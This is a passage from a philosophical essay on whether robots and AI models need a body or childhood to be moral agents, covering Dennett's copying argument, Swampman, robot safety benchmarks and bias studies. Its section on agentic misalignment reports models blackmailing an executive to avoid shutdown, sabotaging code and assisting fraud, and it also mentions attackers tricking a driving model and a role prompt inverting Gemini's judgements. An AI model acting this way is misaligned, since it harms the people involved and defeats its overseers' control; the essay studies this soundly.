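Bakshi says the available evidence doesn't establish the strong version of the embodiment claim, that a system without a body can't achieve general intelligence. He defends a moderate version, that grounding in a body provides cognitive structures that training on language alone can't. Even if he's right, that limit doesn't apply to a robot that has practised on thousands of tasks, because it hasn't trained on language alone.

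*Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) gives a reason to suspect that current robots lack something. It compares them with a child aged seven or younger, who can do simple tasks at which robots still fail after training on more than a million recorded movements. It attributes the difference to how the nervous system is organised. When a cup slips, the child's sense of touch triggers a tighter grip within a tenth of a second, before she could see the cup move. She also keeps learning, while a robot's makers usually train it only once, before deployment, and careless retraining can erase what it knew. Designers might build both abilities into a robot without giving it a childhood.

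### The ASIMOV benchmark

A robot that can pack a suitcase can also hurt somebody, so Google DeepMind built a set of questions about what robots and people should and shouldn't do. The questions test judgement and don't require a robot to move. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) names the set ASIMOV, after the science-fiction writer who invented the Three Laws of Robotics.

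Some questions come from photographs of homes and offices. One AI model generates an idea for a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on a table, and another edits it into the photograph. The right answer depends on the situation, since picking up the chainsaw may be fine for a demolition robot but is clearly wrong for a robot butler clearing the dinner plates. Other questions come from American hospital records of injuries. In one, a school caretaker has just mopped the hallway and the pupils are about to change classes, and the question is whether he should leave without putting out a warning sign.

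The score is the percentage of answers that match human judgements. On the injury questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 89.7% and GPT-4 Turbo 90.6%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 83.6% across the whole benchmark. These models had never experienced an injury, yet their answers about injuries usually matched human judgements. Still, a robot that misjudges one situation in ten would be dangerous in a kitchen.

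Sermanet and colleagues also tried giving the models a "constitution", a written list of rules to check each instruction against. Gemini's score on the injury questions rose to 94.7% with a constitution that Gemini had generated, but fell slightly, to 87.6%, with Asimov's Three Laws. The rules also caused problems. During a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because a rule required care with fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, giving the reason that an egg is a living thing, though Sermanet and colleagues point out that people also disagree about whether it is.

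### Robots that would take a walking stick

Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2024) reported harsher results in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*. They asked language models to make the kinds of decisions about people that a robot would have to make, and measured the probability of each answer. They again used no physical robot. The prompts included a personal characteristic even when it was irrelevant, because a robot might pick up such facts from conversation or a camera.

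| Decision | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How far to trust a fellow worker | GPT-3.5 | Low trust for a "mute" person, with a probability above 0.7 |
| How great a security risk someone is | Mistral 7B | High risk for Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people, with a probability of at least 0.7 |
| Which expression to show a blind person | GPT-3.5 | Sadness, or pity when that was an option |
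| Whom to ask to carry a heavy box | GPT-3.5 | A nondisabled person, by an average margin of 0.98 |
| Whom to ask to cook dinner | GPT-3.5 | A nondisabled person, by an average margin of 0.67 |

Hardly anything about being mute makes a person less trustworthy, and many disabled people cook dinner every night.

In a separate test, Hundt and colleagues asked models to rate 31 harmful tasks, including theft, blackmail and taking away people's mobility aids. Some were also impossible, such as telling criminals from other people by their looks. A model failed if it rated any harmful task as acceptable or any impossible task as feasible. According to The Robot Report, every model approved at least one command that could do serious harm. The standard is strict, so a failure gives little evidence of how often a model would go wrong. GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B are also several generations old, and newer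 models may do better.

### Would a body have helped?

The prejudice in these results can't come from a missing body, because the people who wrote the training text had bodies and many of them were prejudiced. A security guard can know what it's like to be stared at and still follow every Arab customer round the shop.

The models seem to have relied on associations between words. They were more likely to predict a dirty room for a "Gypsy" than for a "Romani" person, although both words refer to the same people, many of whom consider "Gypsy" a slur. A robot that had grown up next door to a Romani family might not have learned this prejudice. But children learn prejudice from the adults who raise them, so only a good upbringing would help.

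The harmful tasks are more interesting because the prompt described them as things to move and facts to send. A robot might treat a walking stick as just another object to tidy away. Someone who has hobbled on a sprained ankle would be less likely to, so bodily experience could make the harm easier to notice. But a language model can already explain why a lame man needs his stick, so if it still approves of taking the stick away, it is failing to use knowledge it has.

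Another experiment by Sermanet and colleagues supports this diagnosis. They took seven driving situations in which an attacker had tricked a model into giving a dangerous command, such as to hit a pedestrian, and asked a second model to check the commands. The second model judged five correctly without help, six when told to reason step by step, and all seven when also reminded that the situation was real and involved real people. It had learned nothing new about cars or bodies between these trials. Seven cases are very few, but the same experiment with a thousand would be a good test of whether a failure comes from ignorance.

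The opposite instruction was just as effective. When Sermanet and colleagues told Gemini to act as a bad person who sees good as bad, its agreement with people across the benchmark fell from 83.6% to 33.6%. An actor can play a murderer without becoming more willing to kill, but a model that controls a robot's arms and changes its judgements this easily has a problem that more facts about injuries won't solve.

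Training for robotics didn't obviously help with these questions either. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the report on the system's first version, a Gemini model with extra training in reasoning about physical space did about as well on ASIMOV as an ordinary one. The developers took this as some initial assurance that robots would meet the same safety standards as their other models. The result also suggests that the ordinary model already knew most of what the questions required.

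None of this shows that bodily knowledge is unimportant, because the questions are about whether to do something and rarely about how to do it. A robot could get full marks for saying that it should help an old woman out of her chair, and still bruise her arm when it tried to help.

### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, who directed the Cog project, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that today's humanoids will not become dexterous however much money investors spend on training them. He thinks the main difficulty is the sense of touch. Companies such as Tesla and Figure have tried to teach robots by showing them videos of people at work. These videos show where the fingers go but not what they feel, and the human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, as Loizos (2025) reported in *Famed roboticist says humanoid robot bubble is doomed to burst*.

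People handle objects much less well without touch. In a demonstration by the physiologist Roland Johansson, a person takes a match out of a box and lights it within seconds. After an anaesthetic has numbed their fingertips, the same person fumbles and takes far longer, although they can see the match clearly and have lit matches before.

Brooks also thinks that collecting the missing data will be slow. Speech and image recognition improved quickly because engineers had spent decades learning to record and store sounds and pictures. They have no comparable tradition of recording touch, and the internet has no large store of touch data. Scientific American quotes Brooks as saying that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is "more than ten years away". Six months earlier, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that robots run on, had told journalists that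 a solution was a few years away. Neither estimate is strong evidence of when the problem will be solved.

The best reply to Brooks is that robots may need less touch than people do. In 2024 Google DeepMind taught ALOHA robots to tie shoelaces and hang up shirts. The robots' grippers had no sense of touch, and the operators who controlled them to record the training examples could feel only the controls. So cameras can be enough for some fiddly tasks. A person with numb fingers does badly at such tasks partly because she has always relied on feeling and has not had time to learn another way.

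An operator who pulls a shoelace too hard can see the knot tighten and try again. If she grips an old woman's forearm too hard, the damage is under the skin and doesn't show until the next day, so she can't see the mistake in time to correct it. Brooks's argument is strongest in cases like this, where mistakes also matter most morally.

Engineers can also add touch. In October 2025 the company Figure announced a humanoid with fingertip sensors that it said could detect a weight of three grams. If sensors like these prove durable, robots can begin to collect the data that Brooks says are missing. He may well be right about the delay, but a robot could get the touch and extensive practice he says it needs without starting as an infant.

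### Robots in homes

Homes would be a good place for robots to practise with people they rarely meet in laboratories, such as grandmothers. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a household humanoid priced at 20,000 dollars. If NEO can't do a chore, an employee elsewhere can control it through a headset, with the owner's permission, and the company can use the recordings for training. Remote control is still a common way to teach humanoids, most of which, according to Scientific American, are "learning with teleoperators or in simulators".

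NEO robots could get better at housework over months. That would look a little like Dennett's plan, with a humanoid body, real homes and people who help it learn. But a company would normally combine the recordings from many homes, train one model and send it to every robot. A robot in one home might improve because another robot dropped something in a different home. Dennett wouldn't have objected to the copying, but he expected the copies to come from a single robot's childhood.

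The employees in headsets also had childhoods. If NEO learned from one of them how to help an old woman out of a chair, it would be copying someone who had held real arms for years, although that employee couldn't feel the old woman's arm.

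## Practical need and essential need

Dennett appealed to copying to explain why HAL's need for a humanoid past is only practical. A company relies on copying too when it trains one model and installs it in every household robot. If a humanoid past were essential, no copy could be a moral agent, however well it behaved, because no copy would have had a childhood.

### The copying argument

Dennett makes the argument in a single paragraph. It has seven steps, and the one in bold carries the weight.

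1. When a robot has grown up, its circuits and memory hold everything that its childhood taught it.
2. A finite string of bits can describe all of this completely.
3. A manufacturer can copy the string, so a thousand HALs could exist of which only one had lived through a childhood.
4. Somebody could in principle write the same string by hand, complete with memories of a childhood that never happened.
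5. Machines built from the same string have the same abilities, dispositions, strengths and weaknesses, whether the string came from a life, a copy or an author.
6. **Machines with the same abilities and dispositions deserve the same moral standing.**
7. So a HAL that never had a childhood could be as much a moral agent as one that did.

Dennett guesses that the finished HAL would fill "some number of terabytes". One terabyte is eight trillion bits, so one person typing Turing's thousand digits a day would need about 22 million years to enter it, and would also have to know what to type. But step 4 requires only that there be no obstacle except time and labour.

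Step 6 is a moral claim, and it is ambiguous. A machine's moral standing may depend on whether it is the kind of being that others can hold responsible for what it does from now on. It may also depend on what the machine has already done. Suppose HAL murders Frank Poole and somebody then makes 999 copies of HAL. Every copy has the same character and memory of the murder, but only the original killed him. The copying argument is plausible only if step 6 leaves out guilt for past acts. Dennett can leave it out because his conclusion is only about what a machine must be like to be a moral agent.

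Copying was also part of the plan for Cog. *The Practical Requirements for Making a Conscious Robot* (Dennett, 1994) describes Cog as a series of improving models. Engineers could often copy a skill that the first Cog had learned into Cog-II, which would then have it from the start. If Cog-II reached for a ball and got its hand there without ever having practised, nobody would call its reaching fake.

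### Wine, paintings and a film

Dennett's attack on what he calls *origin chauvinism*, the belief that two otherwise indistinguishable things can differ in value simply because of where they came from, supports step 6. He was writing about consciousness, but the point would apply to moral standing as well. In his example, only the owners of an imaginary Chateau Plonque can make genuine Chateau Plonque, but a perfect imitation is just as good a wine. He says the same of a fake Cézanne that experts can't tell from a real one. He compares origin chauvinism to racism, which also treats people as better or worse because of their ancestry.

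Dennett accepts that origins can matter for legal rights. A shop that sells imitation wine under the Plonque label cheats its customers even if they enjoy it. He also says that an atom-for-atom duplicate of you would be a conscious, living person but might not be entitled to your belongings or deserve your punishments.

Moral agency could depend only on an agent's present state, as a wine's taste depends only on what is in the bottle. It could also depend on the agent's history, as the accuracy of the wine's label does. Foreseeing that someone will get hurt depends only on the agent's present state, but owing someone fifty pounds depends on what happened in the past. A duplicate of the debtor would remember borrowing the money but wouldn't owe it, because the lender lent it only once. Dennett's examples support step 6 if moral agency depends entirely on present state. Someone who thinks that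 a lived history is part of responsibility rejects that assumption, and calling them a chauvinist doesn't prove them wrong.

The painting supports Dennett's point less well than the wine does. Cézanne worked out the composition and the forger only copied it, so Cézanne deserves the credit even if the two canvases match. For the same reason, Dennett credited Deep Blue, and not its designer, with beating Kasparov. Praise for a particular achievement therefore depends on who did what. But this is again a fact about the past, and the forger may still be able to paint something original.

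Dennett's comparison with making *Schindler's List* by animation, without filming actors, supports the point that a need can be real without being essential. He imagines Walt Disney boasting that his studio could make a cartoon nobody could tell from live action. Disney couldn't do it, and in 1994 computer animators couldn't either, "but perhaps only for the time being". If they learned how, actors would no longer be a practical need, and our idea of what a film is wouldn't have to change.

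Dennett concedes that part of the film's power comes from real actors portraying the events. Viewers can think about what the actors must have gone through, and then about what the people in the camps went through. A version with the same frames but no actors would lose some of that power. He answers that cartoons are still real films, even if none could be great. Similarly, a HAL with an invented past might be a real moral agent, although its story about its father's death would move us less once we knew a programmer had written it.

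### Swampman

A string can be copied from an original or written by an author, but it could also arise by chance. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined something like this happening to a human body. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. The bolt reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

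Davidson still thought there was a difference. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because it has never met them. Davidson also didn't see how it could mean anything by the sounds it makes, or have any thoughts. *On Swampkinds* (Millikan, 2014) opens with this passage.

If Davidson is right, step 5 is false. Swampman would have all of Davidson's physical dispositions but couldn't remember or recognise anything. It couldn't commit murder either, since it would have no beliefs or purposes and so no guilty mind.

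*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (Lalor, 1998) explains why some philosophers, including Millikan, reach a similar conclusion. They think that a mental state is about something partly because of what it is *for*, which depends on how it came to exist. Lalor imagines having a heart attack just as an exact double of him, Swampman, appears. Lalor's heart counts as failing because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping blood. Swampman's heart is in the same state but doesn't count as failing, because it has no history that would make pumping its job. A false belief is likewise a belief that has gone wrong, and since on this view nothing in Swampman's head can go wrong, he can't have false beliefs.

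This reasoning counts much more strongly against a machine that arose by chance than against a copy. A copied robot's memory of a cup goes back, through the original robot, to a real cup. A machine with an invented past falls somewhere in between. An author who gives HAL memories of a winter in Chicago knows what Chicago is, so HAL's word "Chicago" is connected to the city through the author. But the father in those memories is made up, like a character in a novel, so HAL's thoughts about him don't refer to a real person.

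*Functionalists* hold that a state is a belief because of what it does, such as how it responds to evidence and combines with desires to produce behaviour. They would reply that Swampman steps out of the way of cars and knows where to find the milk. If we refuse to call the states behind this behaviour beliefs, we explain it no better and probably worse.

Dennett had little patience with the Swampman example, which he compared to asking whether an animal born to a cow would be a shark if it were identical to one, atom for atom. Biologists have good reason to ignore that question, since such an animal would raise more urgent ones than what to call it. But Dennett can't dismiss Swampman just for being far-fetched, because his own step 4 requires 22 million years of typing.

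He could, however, drop step 4. Copying software is routine, and it is enough to show that a moral agent needn't have lived through its own childhood. The argument would then leave open whether *somebody* must have lived through one. It would also avoid Swampman, since a copy doesn't arise by chance.

Lalor proposes a compromise. Suppose Swampman appears just as the man it duplicates is about to wave away a fly. Swampman's hand starts to move in the same way, and at that moment Swampman's states may not be about anything. But if there is a fly near Swampman too, its eyes follow the fly and its hand keeps waving. Lalor argues that the states controlling the hand are by then about the fly. In his view, if Swampman were moved from planet to planet too fast to finish perceiving anything, it would have no thoughts at all.

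Davidson also allowed that Swampman could begin to think once it had acquired a history, but he didn't suggest it could do so this quickly. In the discussion after his 1994 talk, Dennett said something close to Lalor's view. The philosopher Fred Dretske asked whether a conscious system had to be situated in a world, and Dennett answered that even an atom-for-atom duplicate would have to be in some environment and becomes situated as soon as it acts.

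Before HAL kills anyone, it runs a spaceship for months, tracking the ship's position, talking to Poole every day and watching him through its cameras. Even if its memories of childhood were meaningless when it was first switched on, by then it would have thoughts about Poole and the air he needs to breathe. So Davidson's argument might excuse HAL for killing someone in its first second, but not for killing after months of operation, as it does in the film.

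### Values that somebody else chose

HAL might have thoughts and still not be responsible for acting on values that somebody else gave it. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, describes a woman who has worked hard to become exceptionally nice. One night, without her consent, manipulators replace her values with those of a ruthless killer, and the next morning she acts on them. Many people feel that she isn't responsible for what she does. They would blame someone who did the same thing from the same values but had made herself ruthless over many years.

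If they are right, step 6 is false even for future conduct, because two agents with the same dispositions can differ in what others can blame them for. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, by contrast, held that if a man does what he wants and is wholeheartedly behind the desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way", provided the desire fits well with the rest of his mind.

But HAL with an invented past differs from the nice woman because HAL had no earlier character to lose, whereas she lost one that she had made for herself. The condition that Mele defends excuses an agent who had incompatible values for years, was responsible for having them, and lost them through manipulation. It rules out that kind of past but doesn't require an agent to have any past at all, so it doesn't excuse HAL.

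Mele stops there because he can't rule out an agent that is responsible for its very first act. One of his examples is Athena, who magically comes into existence with a full set of beliefs and values and can drop any value she likes. Another is the *minuteling*. Technicians grow a human body without letting it wake up, then give it a complete copy of a real person's psychology, including apparent memories. It wakes up and can live for no more than a minute. Mele puts a minuteling and a normal adult with the same psychology in exactly similar situations, where each must immediately make a serious moral decision. He doesn't take a side on whether the minuteling is responsible for its decision.

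A minuteling is much like a copy of HAL fresh from the factory. Suppose the minuteling and the adult each see a lift door closing on a child's hand, and neither bothers to press the button. The minuteling knows the door will hurt the child, and nobody is forcing it to stand still. It can say that it had no part in becoming callous. The adult may have had some part in becoming callous, but perhaps not much if he grew up among callous people. Anyone who excuses the minuteling completely has to say how much a person must have shaped his own character before he is to blame.

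Fischer and Ravizza (2000) do require a past. In *Replies*, they say an agent is responsible only if it has first gone through a process of taking responsibility. In Mele's summary, the agent must see its choices as having effects in the world, see itself as a fair target for attitudes such as resentment, and base both beliefs on its evidence in an appropriate way. HAL with an invented past would have both beliefs from the start, but its evidence would include memories of apologies it never made.

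They support their view with cases of drunkenness. Suppose two drivers crash because they are equally unable to control their cars, one because he drank too much and the other because somebody spiked his lemonade. Only the first is responsible for his crash. Michael Bratman objected that such cases show only that history matters when an agent lacks control at the time. Bratman thinks that a neurosurgeon who gives someone a new set of desires without consent does wrong, but may still create a responsible agent if the person can respond well to reasons for and against those desires.

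A drunk driver may have no control over the car, but we blame him because he was in control earlier, when he ordered another round with his car keys in his pocket. An agent who is in control now doesn't need an earlier moment of control to make up for a missing one. This explains why history would matter only for agents who lack control, which Fischer and Ravizza find odd.

Functionalists can similarly reply that a belief can serve its function however the agent acquired it, even from false evidence like HAL's. HAL would also soon get real evidence. The first time it gave a wrong forecast and Dave Bowman complained, it would learn that its choices affect people and that people hold it to account. After a few months of this, it might meet even Fischer and Ravizza's condition.

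Dennett's own views on responsibility fit less well with invented pasts than one might expect. According to Reason's review of his book *Freedom Evolves*, his position is well summed up by Mele's principle: "If no one else is responsible for your being in state A, you are." Nobody else is responsible for Swampman's state, so the principle makes Swampman responsible for its own character when it is one second old, which is absurd. HAL's author is responsible for HAL's state, so the principle leaves open whether HAL is responsible too. Parents are also partly responsible for how their children turn out, but we still blame the children once they have grown up.

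*Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* (2009) rejects the idea that responsibility depends on personal history. Dennett, in *Response to De Caro, Lavazza, Lemos, and Pereboom*, would rather look at how friends, laws and policies help or hinder real people's decisions than discuss imaginary neuroscientists. Someone whose parents taught him to steal has a good excuse at ten, but a much weaker one at forty, when he has met honest people, seen his victims cry and had plenty of time to think again. His responsibility seems to depend on whether he could question what his parents taught him, which is largely a fact about what he can do now.

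The same test would excuse the nice woman if she couldn't question her new values, but not if she could have and hadn't done so by morning. Many people would still want to excuse her in the second case, and a functionalist has to say either that they are wrong or that she needed more time.

### A promise that the copy never made

On Tuesday a household robot promises an old woman that it will take her to her husband's grave on Sunday. On Thursday the manufacturer copies the robot's state into a thousand new robots. Each copy remembers the kitchen, her face and making the promise.

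Suppose a robot promises a woman that it will visit her on Sunday, she accepts, and a thousand robots remember the promise. Remembering it isn't enough to create an obligation, because she accepted one promise from one robot, and only that robot can break it.

Suppose an AI has promised to ring a woman on Sunday, and a copy of it remembers promising but doesn't know that it is a copy. If the copy decides not to ring, it breaks no promise, because only the original made one. We could still blame it for being willing to break one, as we could blame a man who steals an umbrella and later finds out that it was his own. If the copy learns that it is a copy, it can stop worrying about the call. If it then hears on Saturday that the original has broken down, it should ring her, but only because it knows that she will be waiting, which would be a reason for anyone.

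If HAL's past is invented, the kitchen and the old woman never existed. HAL might go to the address it remembers and find a car park. It has let nobody down, but its author has treated it badly by making it worry about an obligation it never had.

A functionalist can accept all of this. The copy and the HAL with the invented past both understand what a promise is, and the next promise either one makes will bind it as firmly as anyone else's would. The old woman could reasonably trust a copy as much as the original, because this kind of trust is an expectation about future behavior. But she should thank the original for last month's shopping, because the original did it.

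Moving a mind is harder to deal with than copying one. Dennett expected that Cog could leave its body and move into a computer. Suppose the manufacturer moves the original robot's state into a new body on Thursday and wipes the old one. Most people would say that the robot still owes the visit. Now suppose the technician forgets to wipe the old body. Two robots remember promising, and it is no longer obvious that the one in the new body owes her anything, although it has the same string of bits whether or not the old body is wiped. So we can't tell from the string who made the promise. Mele asks a similar question about whether the minuteling and the person it came from are two people or, at first, one person in two places. He thinks they are two.

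Step 6 therefore has to leave out promises, debts and thanks for past favours, along with guilt. The remaining claim, that a copy can be held responsible for what it does next, is all that Dennett needs.

### What would refute each kind of need

Language models ended the practical need for a childhood, at least for the knowledge they could get from text, but no philosopher had to give up a theory of responsibility as a result. Fischer and Ravizza's followers can accept this because they think an agent's history is part of what responsibility is, rather than just the easiest way to get something else.

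| Suppose that | Raising a robot is the only practical way | A responsible agent must have a lived history |
|---|---|---|
| A machine gets all the knowledge it needs more cheaply from text | False | Unaffected |
| Raising a robot always costs too much to finish | False, since it isn't a practical way either | Unaffected |
| A robot grows up and becomes responsible | Unaffected, since another way might work too | Unaffected |
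| An agent could be responsible for its very first act | Unaffected | False |

The minuteling could be the counterexample in the last row, but people who disagree about history also disagree about whether it is responsible.

Even if a moral agent needs a lived history, it needn't have lived it in a human-like body. Fischer and Ravizza require an agent to have come to see its choices as its own and itself as answerable for them. A program that plans a hospital's night shifts might send one assistant to lift a patient who needs two, receive an angry complaint from a nurse, and plan differently for the rest of the year. It would then have its own history of mistakes and complaints without ever having had a human-like body. Anyone who claimed that it also needed such a body would have to argue that an agent can't learn to accept blame without one. Dennett never argued that, and the example gives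 no reason to believe it.

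## Whether a moral agent must also care and be vulnerable

A program that plans a hospital's night shifts could learn from a nurse's complaint without caring that she was angry. The philosopher John Haugeland thought the trouble with artificial intelligence in general was that computers "don't give a damn". If he was right, Dennett was looking for the wrong thing. A machine could learn everything a competent adult knows, from text or from a childhood, and still not be a moral agent, because nothing would matter to it.

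The complaint that computers don't care could mean that nothing matters to them. If so, it is hard to see how a computer could have purposes of its own, and without purposes it can't have a guilty mind. But the complaint could also mean just that other people don't matter to computers, which is usually no excuse. A court would convict a man who poisoned his aunt to inherit her house, even if he cared only about the house. So a moral agent may have to care about something, but not necessarily about other people. Psychopaths are a harder case, because some philosophers think that a person who can't be moved by other people's suffering can't respond to moral reasons.

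### What could matter to Cog

In his 1994 talk, Dennett took up Haugeland's claim that nothing matters to traditional AI programs. The claim left out robots, so Dennett asked whether Haugeland would admit that something could matter to the robot Cog. Cog's team had deliberately made it as responsible as possible for its own welfare.

The robot Cog had motors sticking out of its elbows, where they could easily hit something. The team chose to protect them with patches of sensitive skin rather than armour. The skin would set off an alarm on contact, and the team hoped Cog would quickly learn to keep its elbows out of the way. Dennett wrote that Cog would be "bothered" when something thwarted its built-in preferences and "pleased" when something furthered them. He expected sceptics to reply that this wasn't real pleasure or pain. He allowed that it might be "cartoon pleasure and pain", but thought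 the same might be true of clams and houseflies, and that sceptics now had to explain the difference.

A fly that can't look after itself dies, but if Cog's alarm failed and Cog wrecked a motor, a student would replace the motor and Cog would be no worse off by the following week. The alarm therefore served to save the laboratory money at least as much as to protect Cog.

The philosophers of biology Barandiaran and Almendros argue that an autonomous agent must be the product of its own activity and must generate its own norms or goals. They say a language model does neither, and that its activity doesn't directly affect it. Cog would do slightly better, since a careless swing of its arm could break it, but it would still fail because it didn't build or repair itself. The demand for self-made norms is harder to defend, because babies don't choose their first preferences either. They get them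 from evolution, much as Cog would have got its preferences from the graduate students who worked on it.

### People who know the rules and break them

Brain damage can impair people's behavior without removing their knowledge of how to behave. Adults with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the lower and inner surfaces of the front of the brain, typically score normally on tests of language, memory and intelligence. But *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* lists egocentricity, a lack of empathy and poor decisions among their core problems. They can still state social rules, and in a laboratory they can even solve social problems in words.

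In 1999 Steven Anderson, Antonio Damasio and colleagues at the University of Iowa studied what happens when the damage comes before a child has learned any rules. They had only two patients, a woman of 20 who had been run over at fifteen months and a man of 23 who had had a brain tumour removed at three months. Both had normal intelligence, devoted parents and well-adjusted siblings. The woman stole, lied constantly and was dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs. The man ran up debts, threatened people and failed to support a child he had fathered, and neither patient showed any guilt.

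Unlike people injured as adults, these two also reasoned poorly about moral dilemmas. They focused mostly on how to avoid punishment, at a level typical of ten-year-olds. In a gambling game, they kept choosing options that paid well at once and cost more later. Healthy players begin to sweat slightly before a risky choice. The two patients didn't, although a loud noise made them sweat normally. People who suffered similar damage as adults play the game in much the same way.

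Anderson's team suggested that the early damage might have disrupted learning from reward and punishment, so that the two patients never acquired the moral knowledge their parents and teachers tried to teach them. If so, a childhood teaches morality only to someone who already responds to praise, blame and other people's distress in roughly the right way. This is a problem for Dennett's plan, because Cog's builders would have had to supply those responses before its upbringing could teach it morality.

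The study had only two patients, and the researchers knew of only two earlier cases. A later study of seven people with early prefrontal damage found a similar pattern in five, while one had no significant social or intellectual impairment. Children with damage elsewhere in the brain did not show the pattern, so brain injury alone doesn't explain it. This kind of injury also doesn't explain psychopathy in general. Daniel Tranel, who worked on the research, points out in Iowa Now's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* that a typical psychopath's brain looks normal on a scan.

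The adult patients aren't a perfect example of knowledge without concern either. Greene and Haidt (2002) note that they are more likely to hurt themselves than other people, so their problem isn't simply indifference to others. Some of their moral judgements also change. According to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, they are more likely than other people to approve of harming one person to benefit a greater number, and they do so without the usual bodily response. This suggests that feeling influences what people think is right as well as what they do, though it doesn't make the patients' judgement wrong, since many philosophers would agree with it.

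All these patients had living bodies that could be hurt. The woman in the 1999 study repeatedly put herself in physical and financial danger and learned very little from it. Being vulnerable is therefore not enough to make someone care about other people, or even look after themselves.

### Models that call an act wrong and do it

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, tested models from several companies in a position similar to HAL's. In one fictional scenario, a model working for a firm learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The researchers had left the model no ethical way to reach its goal. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reports that the models preferred ethical options but consistently chose harm over failure when they had none.

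Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 96% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 95%, GPT-4.1 80% and DeepSeek-R1 79%, according to *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives*. The models' written reasoning acknowledged the ethical issues before they acted. Grok 3 Beta's reasoning described the plan as "risky and unethical" and then recommended it.

The blackmail results show that a model can produce the right moral judgement without that judgement controlling what it does. The adult patients suggest that people can be like this too. The results are weaker evidence that the models knew blackmail was wrong and didn't care, because a model's written reasoning may not be what produces its behaviour. The model may also have been continuing the kind of story in which a cornered computer fights back. Its training text contains many such stories, including HAL's.

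Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this test, meaning that none ever resorted to blackmail. One successful method was to train a model on conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and could get what they reasonably want by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Training on only three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on situations much closer to the test, and was about 28 times as efficient.

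A model can learn to pass a test without learning much else. After training on situations designed to tempt it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate close to zero. But in situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models did. Learning to give good advice seems to have carried over to new situations better than practice at resisting one kind of temptation.

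These models' behaviour improved without anyone giving them a body, a childhood or anything to lose, but it didn't become reliable in every situation. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe four further failures in leading models working as autonomous agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. The perfect scores are also Anthropic's report on its own models, in a scenario it had already published.

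### Robots that can be hurt

Some researchers want to make robots capable of concern by giving them bodies they have to look after. In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, one of the scientists who had studied the two young patients, proposed robots with something like *homeostasis*, the process that keeps a living thing's internal state within the limits it can survive. They suggested soft materials full of sensors, so that the robot would register a tear or a squeeze anywhere on its body. The robot would judge its actions partly by how they affected its own condition. They hoped it might then care about what it did in a way that a machine pursuing somebody else's goals does not.

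The roboticist Minoru Asada made a related proposal about artificial pain the same year. In his working hypothesis, a robot would first feel pain itself and later come to share the pain of others through a system modelled on mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same. Empathy and then morality might develop from there. People born unable to feel pain are still moral agents, so pain can't be essential, but it might be a convenient way to teach a robot what harm is.

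In 2023 Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, argued that artificial empathy without feeling is dangerous. Most work in the field teaches machines to recognise emotions and display suitable ones. A machine with only those skills would resemble a con man who can tell that a widow is lonely and sound sympathetic without feeling any sympathy. They concluded that robots need to be vulnerable themselves to be safe for others.

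### Two agents and one supply of food

Man and Naoto Yoshida then tested part of this idea in a simulation, described in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024). They based it on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh with a neighbour who had none. In the simplest version, one agent, the Possessor, has food, and another, the Partner, can only wait.

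1. Each agent's energy is High or Low. At every step, High energy has a one in ten chance of dropping to Low, where it stays until the agent gets food.
2. At every step, the Possessor either eats, which makes its own energy High, or passes the food, which makes the Partner's energy High.
3. If either agent stays Low for ten steps, the run ends. Otherwise it can last for 2,000 steps.
4. The Possessor learns by trial and error, and its reward is any reduction in its *drive*, a number that measures how far it is from the state it should be in. The drive is about 0.05 when its energy is High and 3.0 when it is Low.

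Yoshida and Man then varied whether the Possessor could observe the Partner's energy and whether the Partner's energy affected the Possessor's drive. They trained the Possessor 20 times under each condition.

| Condition | Observes the Partner's energy | Partner's energy affects its drive | What the Possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Hardly ever to pass food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Hardly ever to pass food |
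| Affective empathy | No | Yes | To pass food often, whether or not the Partner needed it |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | To pass food mainly when the Partner needed it |

In the last two conditions, the Possessor's drive was the drive from its own energy plus half of the Partner's drive. This changed its behaviour because passing food to the Partner could now lower the Possessor's drive. Suppose the Possessor's energy is High and the Partner's is Low. If only its own energy counts, the Possessor eats, because eating keeps its drive at 0.05, whereas passing the food carries a one in ten risk of raising it to 3.0, for an average of about 0.35. If half of the Partner's drive counts too, the Possessor's drive starts at about 1.55. Eating leaves it there, whereas passing the food reduces it to about 0.37 on average. If both are Low, the Possessor gains twice as much by feeding itself, so it still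 has more reason to eat than to share.

The same pattern appeared in two harder versions. In one, the Possessor had to carry the food along a row of five squares. In the other, both agents moved around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought food. An injured agent had about 300 steps to live. Although either agent might need rescuing, neither learned to rescue the other without the link between their drives.

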